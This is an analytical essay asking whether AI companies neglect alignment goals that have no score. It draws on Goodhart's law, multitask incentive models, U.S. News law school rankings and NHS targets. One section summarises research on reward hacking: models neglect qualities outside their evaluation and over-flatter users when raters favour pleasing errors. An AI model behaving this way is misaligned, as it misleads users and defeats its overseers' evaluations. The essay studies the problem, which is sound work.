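# Do AI companies neglect the alignment goals they cannot score?

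## What the claim says and when it should hold

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act according to human intentions and values. The companies that build the most capable systems judge much of this work by numerical tests. Research on schools, hospitals and other institutions has found that people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them, which sociologists call reactivity, and sometimes neglect whatever nobody counts. AI companies may likewise neglect the alignment goals that are hardest to score, including openness towards outsiders, answerability for decisions and the effect of a model on its users.

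Economic theory supports this claim only when scored and unscored work compete for the same time, money or attention. Rewarding scored work should then reduce unscored work. If progress on one helps the other, the reward can increase unscored work instead.

### How scores enter the work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models. Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. A safety benchmark works the same way, and might consist of several hundred harmful requests and a rule that counts refusals. The published score is usually a plain average over the items. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* that this treats every item as equally valuable. "Evaluation" is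 a broader term for any organised test of a model, including benchmarks. It also covers probing by experts and trials with users, which may produce a written judgement instead of a number.

Scores shape a model during training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers from the model, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The main model then produces many answers, the reward model gives each one a number, and the training procedure shifts the main model towards answers with higher numbers. This process does not directly strengthen a quality that the number leaves out. Developers also run benchmarks on successive versions of a model, and a drop in a safety score gives them a reason to change something.

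Before releasing a model, a company may consult its safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. If a test result passes a set threshold, the company can be obliged to add safeguards or hold the model back. At launch, the company may publish a system card, a report on the tests it ran, and the announcement often compares the model's scores with those of rivals. A safety score can therefore influence engineers, the managers who approve a release, and customers. When a goal has no score, its supporters have to persuade the same people by argument.

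### Goals that are hard to score

A goal is hard to score if there is no accepted measure of it, or if the available measure misses much of what matters. Transparency, accountability and a model's effect on its users are examples. Transparency means that outsiders can find out how a company builds, tests and uses its AI systems. Accountability means that someone outside a decision can demand reasons for it and impose consequences. A model's effect on its users includes whether they come away better informed, whether they grow dependent on the model, and whether it flatters them into bad decisions.

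Testing a model alone can miss its effects on users. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence warrants. The gap can widen while the model's accuracy stays the same, because people stop checking after a long run of satisfactory answers, and severe failures may be too rare to make them start again. The article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common this is. It does establish that the gap depends on both the model and its user, so it can't be measured by putting a list of questions to the model.

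Transparency and accountability are even further from what benchmarks measure, because benchmarks score models and these two goals belong to organisations. A model could refuse every harmful request on a test while the company that made it kept its training data secret and answered to nobody. Kasneci and Kasneci give the example of human review that exists only on paper, because the reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to overrule the machine. The philosopher LaCroix makes the point more generally in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), arguing that a system can go wrong in its objectives, in the information people have about it, or in whose interests it serves, and that fixing one of these does not guarantee fixing the others. A system might perform almost perfectly and be easy to inspect, yet still serve its developers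 at the expense of the people it affects. LaCroix concludes that alignment is a matter of governance, and adds that researchers have thought comparatively little about how accountability mechanisms work.

So a table of model scores that omits accountability is weak evidence of neglect, because accountability doesn't belong in such a table. The evidence has to come from what companies do: whom they hire, what they publish, and which decisions outsiders can challenge.

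The reason a goal lacks a good number also matters, because the remedy depends on it. Sometimes nobody has tried to produce one. This may be true of calibration debt for many products. A company could compare how often users accept its model's advice with how often the advice was good enough to accept, and the obstacle would be cost and effort. Sometimes a number exists but has poor construct validity, meaning that the test is a poor measure of the property it is supposed to measure. For example, a satisfaction rating is a poor measure of whether an answer helped, because people may rate a wrong answer they like above a correct one they don't.

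Sometimes the goal may not fit on a scale at all. Sociologists use the word commensuration for turning different qualities into amounts on one common scale, and accountability is hard to treat this way. One could count the complaints a company answers and the penalties it pays. But there is no evident way to weigh a user's right to an explanation against a regulator's power to stop a release, and giving users plenty of explanations would not make up for a regulator's lack of that power. LaCroix's question, whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost, raises the same difficulty, since the answer may differ from one affected group to the next. It is often unclear in advance whether a goal cannot be put on one scale or whether nobody has built the test yet.

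### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and plain neglect

Discussions of measurement in AI rely heavily on Goodhart's law, which began as a remark about British banking. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate a statistical relationship between the amount of money in the economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited the relationship's apparent stability as a reason to drop direct limits on lending. In 1971 the British authorities changed how they managed money and credit, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls the experience that followed troublesome. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for the Bank's preferred measure of money, though it held for a narrower one. Goodhart recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that in most developed countries in those years, the relationship that failed worst was almost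 always the one for the measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

He turned the observation into a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Australia in 1975. He wrote that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 discussion of examinations, according to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a reference entry on open scholarship. Manheim and Garrabrant remark that people have applied the law so widely that its meaning may now be ambiguous. The narrow sense that matters for AI companies is that a measure becomes less informative once people aim at it.

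Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, stated a related law in the 1970s, and his arguably came first. The more a society uses a number to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt that number, and the more likely the number is to distort the activity it was meant to track. In one of Campbell's examples, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, private contractors earned money according to their pupils' gains on a test, and they taught the pupils the answers to questions on it.

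Texarkana is a case of gaming, which means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to reflect. Neglect of unmeasured goals is different because it can happen even when the score is accurate. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the classic economic treatment of the subject, describes a teacher of each kind. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography class the answers to a state test of basic skills, so her pupils' scores no longer reflected what they knew. Critics of test-based pay were concerned about a teacher who does teach the basic skills better, but drops curiosity, creative thinking and writing to make room. That teacher's pupils get accurate scores, but the scores don't measure what the pupils have lost.

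"Crowding out" is a fall in effort on one goal caused by measuring or rewarding another. Proving it requires different evidence from proving gaming. An investigator can expose a gamed score by giving the same pupils or model a new test of the same skill, but retesting basic skills will not reveal that a class has stopped writing essays. Much of the published criticism of AI benchmarks concerns gaming, and proof that companies inflate a safety score does not by itself prove that they neglect transparency.

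Optimising a measure until it loses its meaning does not always harm the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, a score M is the sum of the true goal G and a discrepancy ξ, and optimisation means selecting only cases in which M is very high. Suppose G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 2 and 1 respectively. Among the cases with the highest scores, the correlation between score and goal then shrinks towards zero, as Goodhart's law suggests. Yet the goal keeps rising, by about two thirds of a point for every extra point of score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this outcome benign. They also construct a "strong" case, in which extreme values of ξ are far more common than extreme values of G and tend to occur when G is low. In that case, the goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises. Which case applies to a given safety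 benchmark is an empirical question, since nobody observes G directly.

### An agent with several tasks

Goodhart's and Campbell's laws describe what happens to a measure and the activity it tracks. The standard theory of unmeasured work is Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent, such as a teacher, who has several tasks or one task with several aspects. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task (t1, t2, ...) and bears a cost C that depends on all the efforts together. The principal gains a benefit B from the efforts but sees only noisy signals of some of them, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of signal. Incentive pay in this model therefore not only makes people work harder but also directs their attention among tasks, which simpler models miss.

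Unlike earlier models, this one also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus, because they like it up to a point or care about the result. Without that assumption, there would be no unscored effort to lose.

Suppose that basic skills (task 1) are measurable and higher-order thinking (task 2) is not. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus for basic skills, if the teacher is to do some of both, is

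α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task, r is the agent's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the test. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task grows more burdensome as the agent does more of it. Crowding out depends on C₁₂, which is positive if work on one task makes the other more burdensome (economists call such tasks substitutes) and negative if it makes the other less burdensome (complements). *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) applies the same definitions to AI. When the tasks are substitutes, the second term in the numerator lowers the best bonus, which can even become negative, meaning the principal would do well to discourage the measured task.

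A simplified example makes the mechanism visible. A safety team divides its effort between scored work, t1, such as raising a benchmark result, and unscored work, t2, such as explaining the model's weaknesses to outsiders. Each unit of scored work brings a reward b, which might be praise, promotion or permission to launch. The team also cares about both kinds of work for their own sake, at m = 6 per unit. It chooses t1 and t2 to maximise

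b·t1 + m(t1 + t2) − ½(t1² + t2²) − k·t1·t2

The squared terms make each task more tiring the more of it the team does, and k plays the part of C₁₂. At the team's best choice, one more unit of either task brings in exactly what it costs. For scored work this means b + 6 = t1 + k·t2, and for unscored work 6 = t2 + k·t1. The solution is

t1 = 6/(1 + k) + b/(1 − k²)
t2 = 6/(1 + k) − k·b/(1 − k²)

The reward b always raises scored work. It lowers unscored work if k is positive, has no effect on it if k is zero, and raises it if k is negative.

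| How the tasks relate | k | (t1, t2) with b = 0 | (t1, t2) with b = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | (4, 4) | (10, 1) |
| They are independent | 0 | (6, 6) | (10.5, 6) |
| They help each other | −0.5 | (12, 12) | (18, 15) |

So the same reward can cut unscored work by three quarters, leave it unchanged, or increase it by a quarter. Whether the cut makes the overall result worse depends on how the two kinds of work are valued. Where the tasks compete, total effort still rises from 8 to 11, which is an improvement if both kinds of work count equally and their values add. If each kind is worth little without the other, the product of the two efforts is a better measure of value, and it falls from 16 to 10.

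Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a sharper result for this last sort of case. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. If the job is worthless without some of those unmeasured qualities, and each hour spent on one task leaves an hour less for the others, then the best contract contains no bonus at all, even for a builder who does not mind risk. Their evidence comes largely from how firms write contracts. For instance, electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff rather than independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. That fits the theory but does not directly show anyone neglecting unmeasured duties.

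The theory does not give the value of k for an AI company. Scored and unscored work plausibly compete when the same researchers do both in the weeks before a launch, or when both draw on the same computing time. They might help each other if careful records from testing also made it easier to inform the public. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the problem shrinks, and may vanish, when different people can do the measurable and the unmeasurable tasks. A company with a separate staff for public reporting would therefore be less exposed to the problem than one that asked its benchmark team to write the reports in spare hours, although the two staffs could still compete for budget.

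Recent work applies the model to AI, with different parties as principal and agent. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), the agent is the AI model and the evaluation system takes the place of the bonus. Wang and Huang prove that the AI model never puts more effort into qualities outside the evaluation than the designer would want, and generally puts in less. One of their examples, flattery, is slightly different. If raters cannot easily tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing error, the reward gives user satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the AI model puts too much effort into pleasing users.

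Wang and Huang's proof builds in its conclusion by assuming that the agent has a fixed budget of effort, so more effort on one quality always means less for the rest. That assumption is reasonable for a model with a limited amount of computation per answer, but much less so for a company, which can hire people and buy computers, and whose tasks may support one another. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect crowding out in a model's behaviour, but little evidence about whether the model's maker neglects transparency.

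The version by Haupt and colleagues is closer to the question about companies. A benchmark designer decides how much each test item counts, and an AI company responds by choosing how much to spend on different ways of improving its model. In the simplest case, with one item and one kind of effort, the best weight for the item is

v* = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how readily effort improves it, s is the noise in the result and r is the company's dislike of risk. An item that is valuable but noisy, or expensive to improve, should count for less than its value alone would suggest. In the full model, with many items, the company spends nothing for the sake of an item with no weight. Such an item improves only if some activity that raises the scored items happens to raise it as well. This is the table's bottom row again in another form, minus any care for the work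 itself.

Haupt and colleagues then estimated the cheapest way to improve each item in a standard collection of benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on examples of good answers, was cheapest for half of the items. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is adjusted according to a score, was cheapest for a third. Pretraining, the long first stage on large amounts of text, was cheapest for only 14 per cent. They infer that equal weights would steer companies towards whatever fine-tuning can raise. But the estimates come from a family of small research models, and the calculation includes no company's spending, so the study measures an incentive but not how strongly companies respond to it.

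### What would count as evidence

To demonstrate crowding out at an AI company, a researcher would have to show that measured work grew, that unmeasured work fell below what it would otherwise have been, and that measurement was the cause. Growth in measured work is the easiest to document but the weakest evidence, because it occurs in every row of the table.

Shares of effort can mislead in the same way. In the row with independent tasks, unscored work drops from half of the total to 36 per cent, although the team does exactly as much of it as before. Where the tasks help each other, its share drops to 45 per cent even though the team does more of it. Benchmarks could therefore take up a growing part of a company's safety research whether scores reduce unscored work, leave it unchanged or increase it. Absolute amounts are better evidence but still not enough, because a company that triples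 its safety staff may do more unscored work every year and still do less than it would have done without the scores. The investigator needs to compare the same company before and after a score became available, or similar companies with and without one.

It is hardest to show that measurement causes the neglect, because AI companies have other reasons to neglect the same goals, such as commercial pressure. A company in a hurry to launch may cut any work that does not sell, whether or not it has a score. If it cuts scored and unscored safety work equally, that counts against measurement as the explanation. The two causes can also combine. If customers compare models by their scores, competition raises the reward b, and commercial pressure then contributes to the neglect through measurement.

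Competition and legal risk give companies reasons to avoid transparency in particular, and neither has much to do with how well anyone can score it. A company that describes its data and methods helps its competitors, which would be a reason for silence even if an excellent index of transparency existed. A frank written account of a known fault may later become evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers have grounds to advise against writing it. One test is to look at goals that are equally hard to score but cheap and harmless for a company to pursue. If companies attend to those and neglect only the ones that expose them to rivals or courts, difficulty of measurement is probably not the main cause.

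Lack of interest is the simplest rival explanation and perhaps the easiest to mistake for crowding out. In the table's row for independent tasks, a team that valued unscored work at 1 per unit instead of 6 would do one unit of it at any level of reward. The team in the top row also does one unit once the reward has reduced its unscored work, so an observer who saw only this later period would find both teams doing about 10 units of scored work and one of unscored work. The observer could tell them apart only from records kept before the reward, which would show that the top-row team used to do four units of unscored work and the other never did more than one.

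## How rankings changed American law schools

Applicants in 1987 had trouble finding reliable information about the relative quality of American law schools, according to Frye and Ryan's *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* (2025). That year *U.S. News & World Report* published its first ranking of the schools, which became the one people meant when they spoke of a school's rank. In an interview, Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder's *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (2021), the sociologist Wendy Espeland explains that she chose to study law school rankings partly because the U.S. News ranking was still fairly new, so people with long careers could describe the schools before and after it.

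### The formula and the interviews

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Espeland and Sauder examine how a public measure changes the institutions it describes. Researchers often treat this effect, called reactivity, as a nuisance that spoils their data. The study draws on 136 open-ended interviews with people from 70 of the roughly 190 accredited law schools, and on visits to seven schools.

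At the time, 40 per cent of a school's score came from its reputation, which U.S. News measured by asking legal academics, lawyers and judges to rate the schools. Selectivity made up 25 per cent and depended mostly on entering students' undergraduate grades and scores on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Another 20 per cent depended on whether graduates found jobs and passed the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. The last 15 per cent was for faculty resources. Nothing in the formula directly rewarded a school for helping students without money or for serving a poor region. U.S. News also applied the same formula to schools with different purposes, including those that mainly trained lawyers for public service.

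### How a rank can make itself true

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a belief that becomes true because people act on it. Espeland and Sauder describe four ways law school rankings became self-fulfilling.

Rankings changed law schools partly through outsiders such as applicants. Suppose two schools are almost equally good, and U.S. News places one 30th and the other 38th. Strong applicants who take the gap seriously choose the higher-ranked school. Its median LSAT score rises, the other school's falls, and the next ranking reflects a real difference where there was hardly any before. In the 2021 interview, Espeland calls this a strange reversal of power. Applicants are among the least powerful people in legal education, but deans had to pay attention to them because their choices affected the rankings.

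Rankings can also influence the reputation survey, which makes up the largest part of a school's score. Hardly anyone knows much about all 190 law schools, so last year's ranking is a convenient guide for filling in this year's form. To the extent that respondents use it, that part of the score repeats earlier scores.

University budgets can also make rankings self-fulfilling. If the central administration gives more money to a law school that has risen in the rankings, or that promises to, the school can use the money to improve its rank.

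Finally, schools with their own ideas of a good legal education start to recruit, spend and hire according to what U.S. News counts, and come to resemble the kind of school its formula favours. This matters most for unscored goals, because the formula probably leaves out whatever made each school different.

The evidence on applicants is mixed. Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?*, a statistical companion to the interviews, found that rank affected the admissions decisions of both students and schools. Frye and Ryan looked for the same effect in data from 2014 to 2023 and did not find it. They scored each entering class on its LSAT results and undergraduate grades, ranked the schools by that score, and compared each school's yearly change in this ranking with the change in its U.S. News rank a year earlier. If applicants followed U.S. News, the two changes should have been strongly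 correlated. In the first seven yearly comparisons, the correlation was close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.09. Frye and Ryan conclude that applicants are largely indifferent to changes in rank and that schools can safely ignore them.

The test does not fully support this conclusion. Applicants might ignore a move of three places and still care a great deal about the difference between 10th and 60th. Frye and Ryan's earlier ranking of schools by the students they attracted was broadly similar to the U.S. News list. Deans may also respond to a fall in rank by working harder to recruit students with high scores, as the article acknowledges. If they succeeded, data on the entering class alone would not show how applicants had reacted to the fall.

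In 2023 U.S. News changed its formula, and some well-known schools fell in the ranking. If respondents to its reputation survey mostly copied the ranking, their ratings of these schools should have fallen too. But in 2026 legal academics placed Berkeley joint fifth, although it was 16th overall, and Georgetown joint 11th, although it was 18th, according to TaxProf Blog's *2026-27 U.S. News Law School Peer Reputation Rankings and Overall Rankings* (2026). Either respondents copy the ranking less than Espeland and Sauder's account suggests, or reputations take more than a few years to follow rank changes.

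### What happens when unlike things share a scale

Commensuration, the other mechanism in the study, concerns what people notice. U.S. News scored each school on several qualities, multiplied each score by a weight, and ranked the schools by the sum. The weights made the qualities exchangeable. If each score runs from 0 to 100, a gain of 8 points in selectivity, weighted at 25 per cent, adds 2 points to the total, and so does a gain of 5 points in reputation, weighted at 40 per cent. A free legal clinic for tenants adds nothing unless it improves one of the scores.

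A school's rank leaves out most of what its dean knows about it. Sauder recalls in the 2021 interview that deans had a lot to say about what was special at their schools and were frustrated that outsiders looked only at the rank. Because schools are ranked against each other, a school can also improve and still fall if its rivals improve faster. Espeland says that deans worried about rivals who gained from practices the deans considered inappropriate or even morally repugnant. A dean who refuses to copy those practices loses places to the rivals who use them.

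Commensuration may affect unscored work more deeply than the multitask model allows. The law school study suggests that a ranking can change people's idea of a good school as well as their rewards. Espeland said in 2021 that the concept of reactivity had underplayed how numbers help to create what they measure. Sauder wondered whether deans had become less troubled as they grew used to rankings. Many deans in the study had known law schools without rankings, but newer deans knew about them when they took the job. If Sauder is right, a lack of complaints in later interviews would not prove that the problem had gone away.

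### Money for high scores

Espeland and Sauder group the effects on law schools under three headings: schools moved money, redefined people's work and gamed the numbers.

The clearest threat to an unscored goal came at a self-described "access" school, whose purpose was to educate people who would struggle to get into law school elsewhere. Students with low LSAT scores lowered its median, and the school considered turning them away. The higher median would have accurately described the new class, so this would not have been gaming, but the school would have given up much of its reason for existing. The case closely resembles that of the teacher who drops writing to make room for basic skills, except that Espeland and Sauder report only that the school was considering the change.

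The evidence on scholarships comes from more schools. Interviewees described a shift from need-based scholarships, for students who could not otherwise pay, to merit scholarships, for students with high test scores and grades. Scholarship funds are limited, so money used to attract high scorers is not available for poor students. The multitask model predicts crowding out when two uses compete in this way.

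Data from the American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, also show that spending on merit aid rose and spending on need-based aid fell between 2004 and 2010, according to Diverse's *Blacks, Hispanics Losing Out on LSAT-Based Financial Aid*. In a 2016 survey of 16,424 students at 70 schools, nearly 80 per cent had merit scholarships, according to Taylor's *Law School Scholarships* (2023), and 19 per cent had need-based ones, according to ABA Journal. National Jurist's *Forget need! Scholarships being used to attract higher-quality students* reports a separate survey of schools, in which 52 per cent set aside no scholarship money specifically for need. More than 98 per cent used LSAT scores to decide who got money, and only about 40 per cent considered financial need.

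It is less certain that the ranking caused the shift. An admissions dean at Wake Forest University attributed the shift to falling applications, which left schools competing for a smaller pool of good students. Schools might have competed for them without any ranking, since strong students are also more likely to pass the bar exam. AccessLex's *Federal Loan Limits Looming, Law Schools Need New Playbook Awarding Aid* reports that merit awards have grown much faster than need-based ones across American higher education. Rankings could still be a cause of that wider trend, because U.S. News ranks undergraduate colleges too, but so could something else common to all of higher education. In the interviews, administrators named the ranking as a reason for what they did, which supports it as a cause but can't show how much need-based aid would have survived without it.

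Schools also spent money on brochures about themselves and their achievements, which they sent to the people who vote in the reputation survey. A brochure may raise a school's rating without improving anything a student would notice, so this spending is close to gaming. It may also use money that would otherwise have gone to teaching or student aid.

### Jobs that followed the formula

The ranking also changed how law school staff spent their time. Career offices had to find out what graduates were doing, which took time that staff could have spent advising students. Sauder recalls that associate deans felt the pressure most, since they had to collect the figures on admissions and employment. They knew of colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers weren't high enough, and people who were good at managing numbers were taking over these positions. Several interviewees said that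 universities asked candidates for dean what they would do about the ranking or the school's reputation. Espeland adds that staff sometimes felt the time they spent producing data would have been better spent on other work. These accounts are direct testimony that work on the ranking crowded out other work, though nobody measured the hours.

Law schools gamed the rankings in several ways. Some put applicants with weak LSAT scores into part-time programmes, which U.S. News left out of the median LSAT score at the time. Others hired their own graduates to count them as employed. This hiring later provided something close to a before-and-after test.

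After the financial crisis, when lawyers' jobs were scarce, law schools paid for a growing number of full-time, year-long posts for their graduates. The number of such posts that required a law licence rose from 520 for the class of 2012 to 833 for the class of 2014. U.S. News then announced that it would no longer give these jobs full weight. The law professor Derek Muller asked on his blog, Excess of Democracy, whether schools would now cut them. The number fell by 52 per cent, to 397, for the class of 2015. Above the Law's *Law Schools and the Cynicism of Disappearing Jobs* (2016) called this compelling, if circumstantial, evidence that schools had been gaming the ranking.

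However, the ABA had changed its rules in the same year, so that a school-funded job counted as long-term only if it paid at least $40,000 a year. Organ shows in *Changes in Reporting and Classifying of Law-School-Funded Positions* that some jobs had only been reclassified. With short-term jobs included, the total fell by a third, from 1,015 to 675.

Organ's figures for individual schools make the ranking look even less decisive. Of the 25 schools that had funded the most long-term posts, 14 cut them from 452 to 93 while increasing short-term posts from 8 to 202. At the other 11, long-term posts barely changed (224 to 202). U.S. News had cut the credit for all 25, so the loss of credit cannot by itself explain the difference. Organ explains it by saying that the 11 schools already paid most of these graduates $40,000 or decided to start doing so. But the 14 schools also funded 165 fewer jobs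 in total than the year before. Part of that drop may be because fewer graduates had passed the bar exam, and some schools may have stopped paying for jobs that no longer helped their published figures. The ranking probably had an effect, but a smaller one than the headline figure of 52 per cent suggests.

It is also unclear whether the jobs were a way of gaming the rankings. One writer at Above the Law thought they disguised unemployment, and another thought they could be good for graduates. If they did help graduates, schools withdrew that help when they got less credit for it in the rankings.

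### Accountability to a formula

Public measures such as rankings multiplied because people wanted institutions to be more accountable and transparent. Espeland and Sauder point out that, ironically, being accountable came to mean being auditable, or having figures that an outsider could inspect and compare. A fall in rank had consequences for a school, but nobody had to ask the school for its reasons. A dean who moved money from poor students to high scorers could rise without explaining the decision to anyone, while one who refused could fall because the ranking didn't take reasons into account. Espeland says that deans felt accountable to an "algorithm that you didn't construct", even when they believed they knew what was best for the school. Rankings of AI companies could have the same weakness if a company can earn its place by publishing documents without having to defend its decisions.

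Espeland and Sauder developed the study into a book, *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), which traces the ranking's influence on prospective students, admissions, career services and deans' offices. According to Higher Ed Dive's summary, the harms the book describes include gaming, less diversity and indifference to ethics. Deans were anxious partly because they felt that the ranking compromised their professional judgement. They also feared a fall they could not control, since their school's place depended on what every other school did.

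Neither the article nor the book compares the schools with similar unranked ones, which would have been hard to find because U.S. News covered nearly all accredited law schools. Some schools refused to take part, and their experience may have been different. Interviewees may also have remembered the years before the ranking too fondly, or blamed it for decisions they would have made anyway. So the study is good evidence of how administrators responded to the ranking and what they thought they were giving up, but not of how large the losses were.

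Some deans also thought the ranking useful. It gave applicants a quick comparison that had been hard to get before 1987. A school that improves its career advice in order to rise still helps its students. The effect on unscored goals depends on whether the school added this effort or diverted it from something else, and interviews about the ranking's faults may not reveal the cases where the effort was added.

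### The boycott

In 2021, Espeland saw no sign that anyone would seriously disrupt the rankings. Deans had tried to resist, she said, and had failed because they did not control where applicants chose to study. The book had suggested that law schools might escape the rankings by refusing as a group to send in data, as American dental schools had done.

On 16 November 2022 Yale Law School, which had ranked first every year, announced that it would stop taking part in the U.S. News rankings. Harvard withdrew the same day, as Hurtado and Maglione reported in *'Profoundly flawed': Yale and Harvard law schools dump U.S. News school rankings* (2022). In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report* (2022), Yale's dean, Gerken, made several of the complaints that Espeland and Sauder had heard from administrators. She wrote that millions of dollars in scholarships now went to students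 with the highest scores instead of the greatest need, and that only Harvard and Yale still gave aid entirely according to need. She also objected that U.S. News discounted Yale's own public-interest fellowships so heavily that it effectively counted their holders as unemployed, and that it ignored programmes that forgive the loans of graduates in low-paid public service.

Gerken's statement is useful evidence about incentives, but Yale was an unusual school. It had funded these programmes even though they lowered its score, and had stayed in first place. A school that could lose applicants by falling ten places had less freedom to do this. Yale also stood to gain if U.S. News gave fellowships more credit. The timing suggests another possible motive. According to an article abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Boycotts, Race, and Rankings* (2023), the leading schools withdrew immediately after the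 Supreme Court heard arguments on affirmative action. A school that expected to lose the right to consider race in admissions would have had a new reason to escape pressure over test scores.

Of the 14 schools that traditionally led the ranking, 11 soon joined the boycott, Chicago and Cornell did not, and Virginia was undecided, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law School Boycott of U.S. News Ranking Is a Big Nothing Burger*. The legal commentator David Lat writes in *The New U.S. News Rankings* that the boycott eventually included more than 60 schools. U.S. News still ranked every school, using its own reputation surveys and data that schools already had to give the ABA. The schools could not withhold that data or control applicants' choices.

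The boycott changed the formula. After talks with more than 100 law schools, U.S. News wrote to deans on 2 January 2023, promising to put less weight on reputation and more on what happened to graduates. It was still using the new weights in 2026. The weights before and after the change come from TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023).

| What U.S. News counted | At the time of the 2007 study | 2022 | Since 2023 |
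|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity | 25% | 21% | 10% |
| Jobs and bar exam results | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| Graduates' debt | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Faculty and other resources | 15% | 13% | 7% |

U.S. News also restored full credit for long-term jobs funded by schools, and extended it to graduates who went on to further study. Yale Daily News reported in *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal* that Gerken said talking to the magazine had "only cemented" Yale's decision. Antonin Scalia Law School's *Dean Randall Quote in Article on Changes to US News* collects coverage of other deans' views. One says the changes will help students make better-informed decisions, while another sees little substantial change. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor who has studied the ranking, made a more basic objection in Inside INdiana Business' *US News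 announces changes, but law schools still skeptical of rankings*, saying that U.S. News still did nothing to check whether its method produced a ranking that was useful to students.

### What followed the new formula

Ranks became much less stable. *The US News T14 Is Dead* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) recounts that the same 14 schools filled the top 14 places from 1990 to 2022, with only three small exceptions. That group has since broken up. Texas A&M jumped from 46th to 29th in 2023 and was 22nd by 2025. A school can hardly improve that much in a year, so most of the jump must come from the rankings' new weights. Employment figures also vary more from year to year than reputations do, so schools have a reason to watch them closely.

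Muller predicted that the pressure would move to career offices, though he had no data on whether schools were hiring more careers staff. In Excess of Democracy's *Perhaps the most valuable legal education job in the new USNWR rankings* (2023), he points out that tiny changes in employment could now change a school's rank a lot. He also shows how much the new employment measure leaves out. In the ten schools he expected to be at or near the top on employment, between 97.8 and 99.4 per cent of graduates had outcomes that earned full weight, but the share working at large law firms ranged from 12 per cent at Texas A&M to 71 per cent at Northwestern. A fifth of Yale's graduates had gone into public-interest work. A school could halve that share without lowering its employment score, provided the graduates found other jobs that earned full weight.

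Law schools may be funding more jobs for their graduates again, now that these jobs count for more in the rankings. At Cornell, about 6 per cent of the class of 2014 took school-funded jobs. The share fell to about 1 per cent for the class of 2015, after U.S. News cut the credit for these jobs and the ABA changed its definition. For the class of 2025 it was 3 per cent, according to TaxProf Blog's *Law School Rankings*, and these jobs helped Cornell reach a perfect employment score. This is only one school, and the 2025 figure includes some jobs that do not require a law licence.

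The new formula should also have reduced the pressure to use scholarships to attract students with high test scores, since selectivity now counts less than half as much as before. A surge in applications gave schools a further reason to spend less on scholarships. TaxProf Blog's *Impact of the Law School Applicant Surge on Discount Rates* (2026) reports Muller's finding that average scholarship awards rose anyway, though apparently no faster than inflation. This is some evidence that schools have other reasons to spend on scholarships, such as competition for students, or that they have kept up a habit formed under the old ranking. The averages do not separate merit aid from need-based aid, so they can't show whether poorer students have gained.

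Graduates' debt, by contrast, was once scored and no longer is. If the score had led schools to keep costs down, debts should now grow faster than they otherwise would. Gerken argued that the measure had backfired, because a school could improve its figure by admitting students rich enough not to borrow. If she was right, dropping it should make schools more willing to admit students who need loans, which could also raise average debt. To separate the two explanations, an investigator would have to look at new students' family incomes as well as graduates' debt.

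## Targets and bonus pay in the English health service

Interviews with law school staff could not show how much the ranking had reduced need-based aid or student advice. Medical records allow a better estimate of such losses, because family doctors record much of the care they give whether or not they are paid extra for it. In the 2000s the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's tax-funded health system, began to pay family doctors partly by score and to rate English hospitals partly on how long patients waited. Researchers then measured what happened to some of the care that the scores left out.

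### A bonus for family doctors

The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which began in April 2004, made up to a quarter of family doctors' income depend on numerical targets. It had 76 clinical indicators, such as the share of diabetic patients whose blood pressure the practice had recorded, and 70 more for organisation and patients' experience. On most indicators, a practice earned points once it met the target for 40 per cent of eligible patients, and earned more as that share rose, up to a maximum. In 2007 full marks were worth about £31,000 per doctor.

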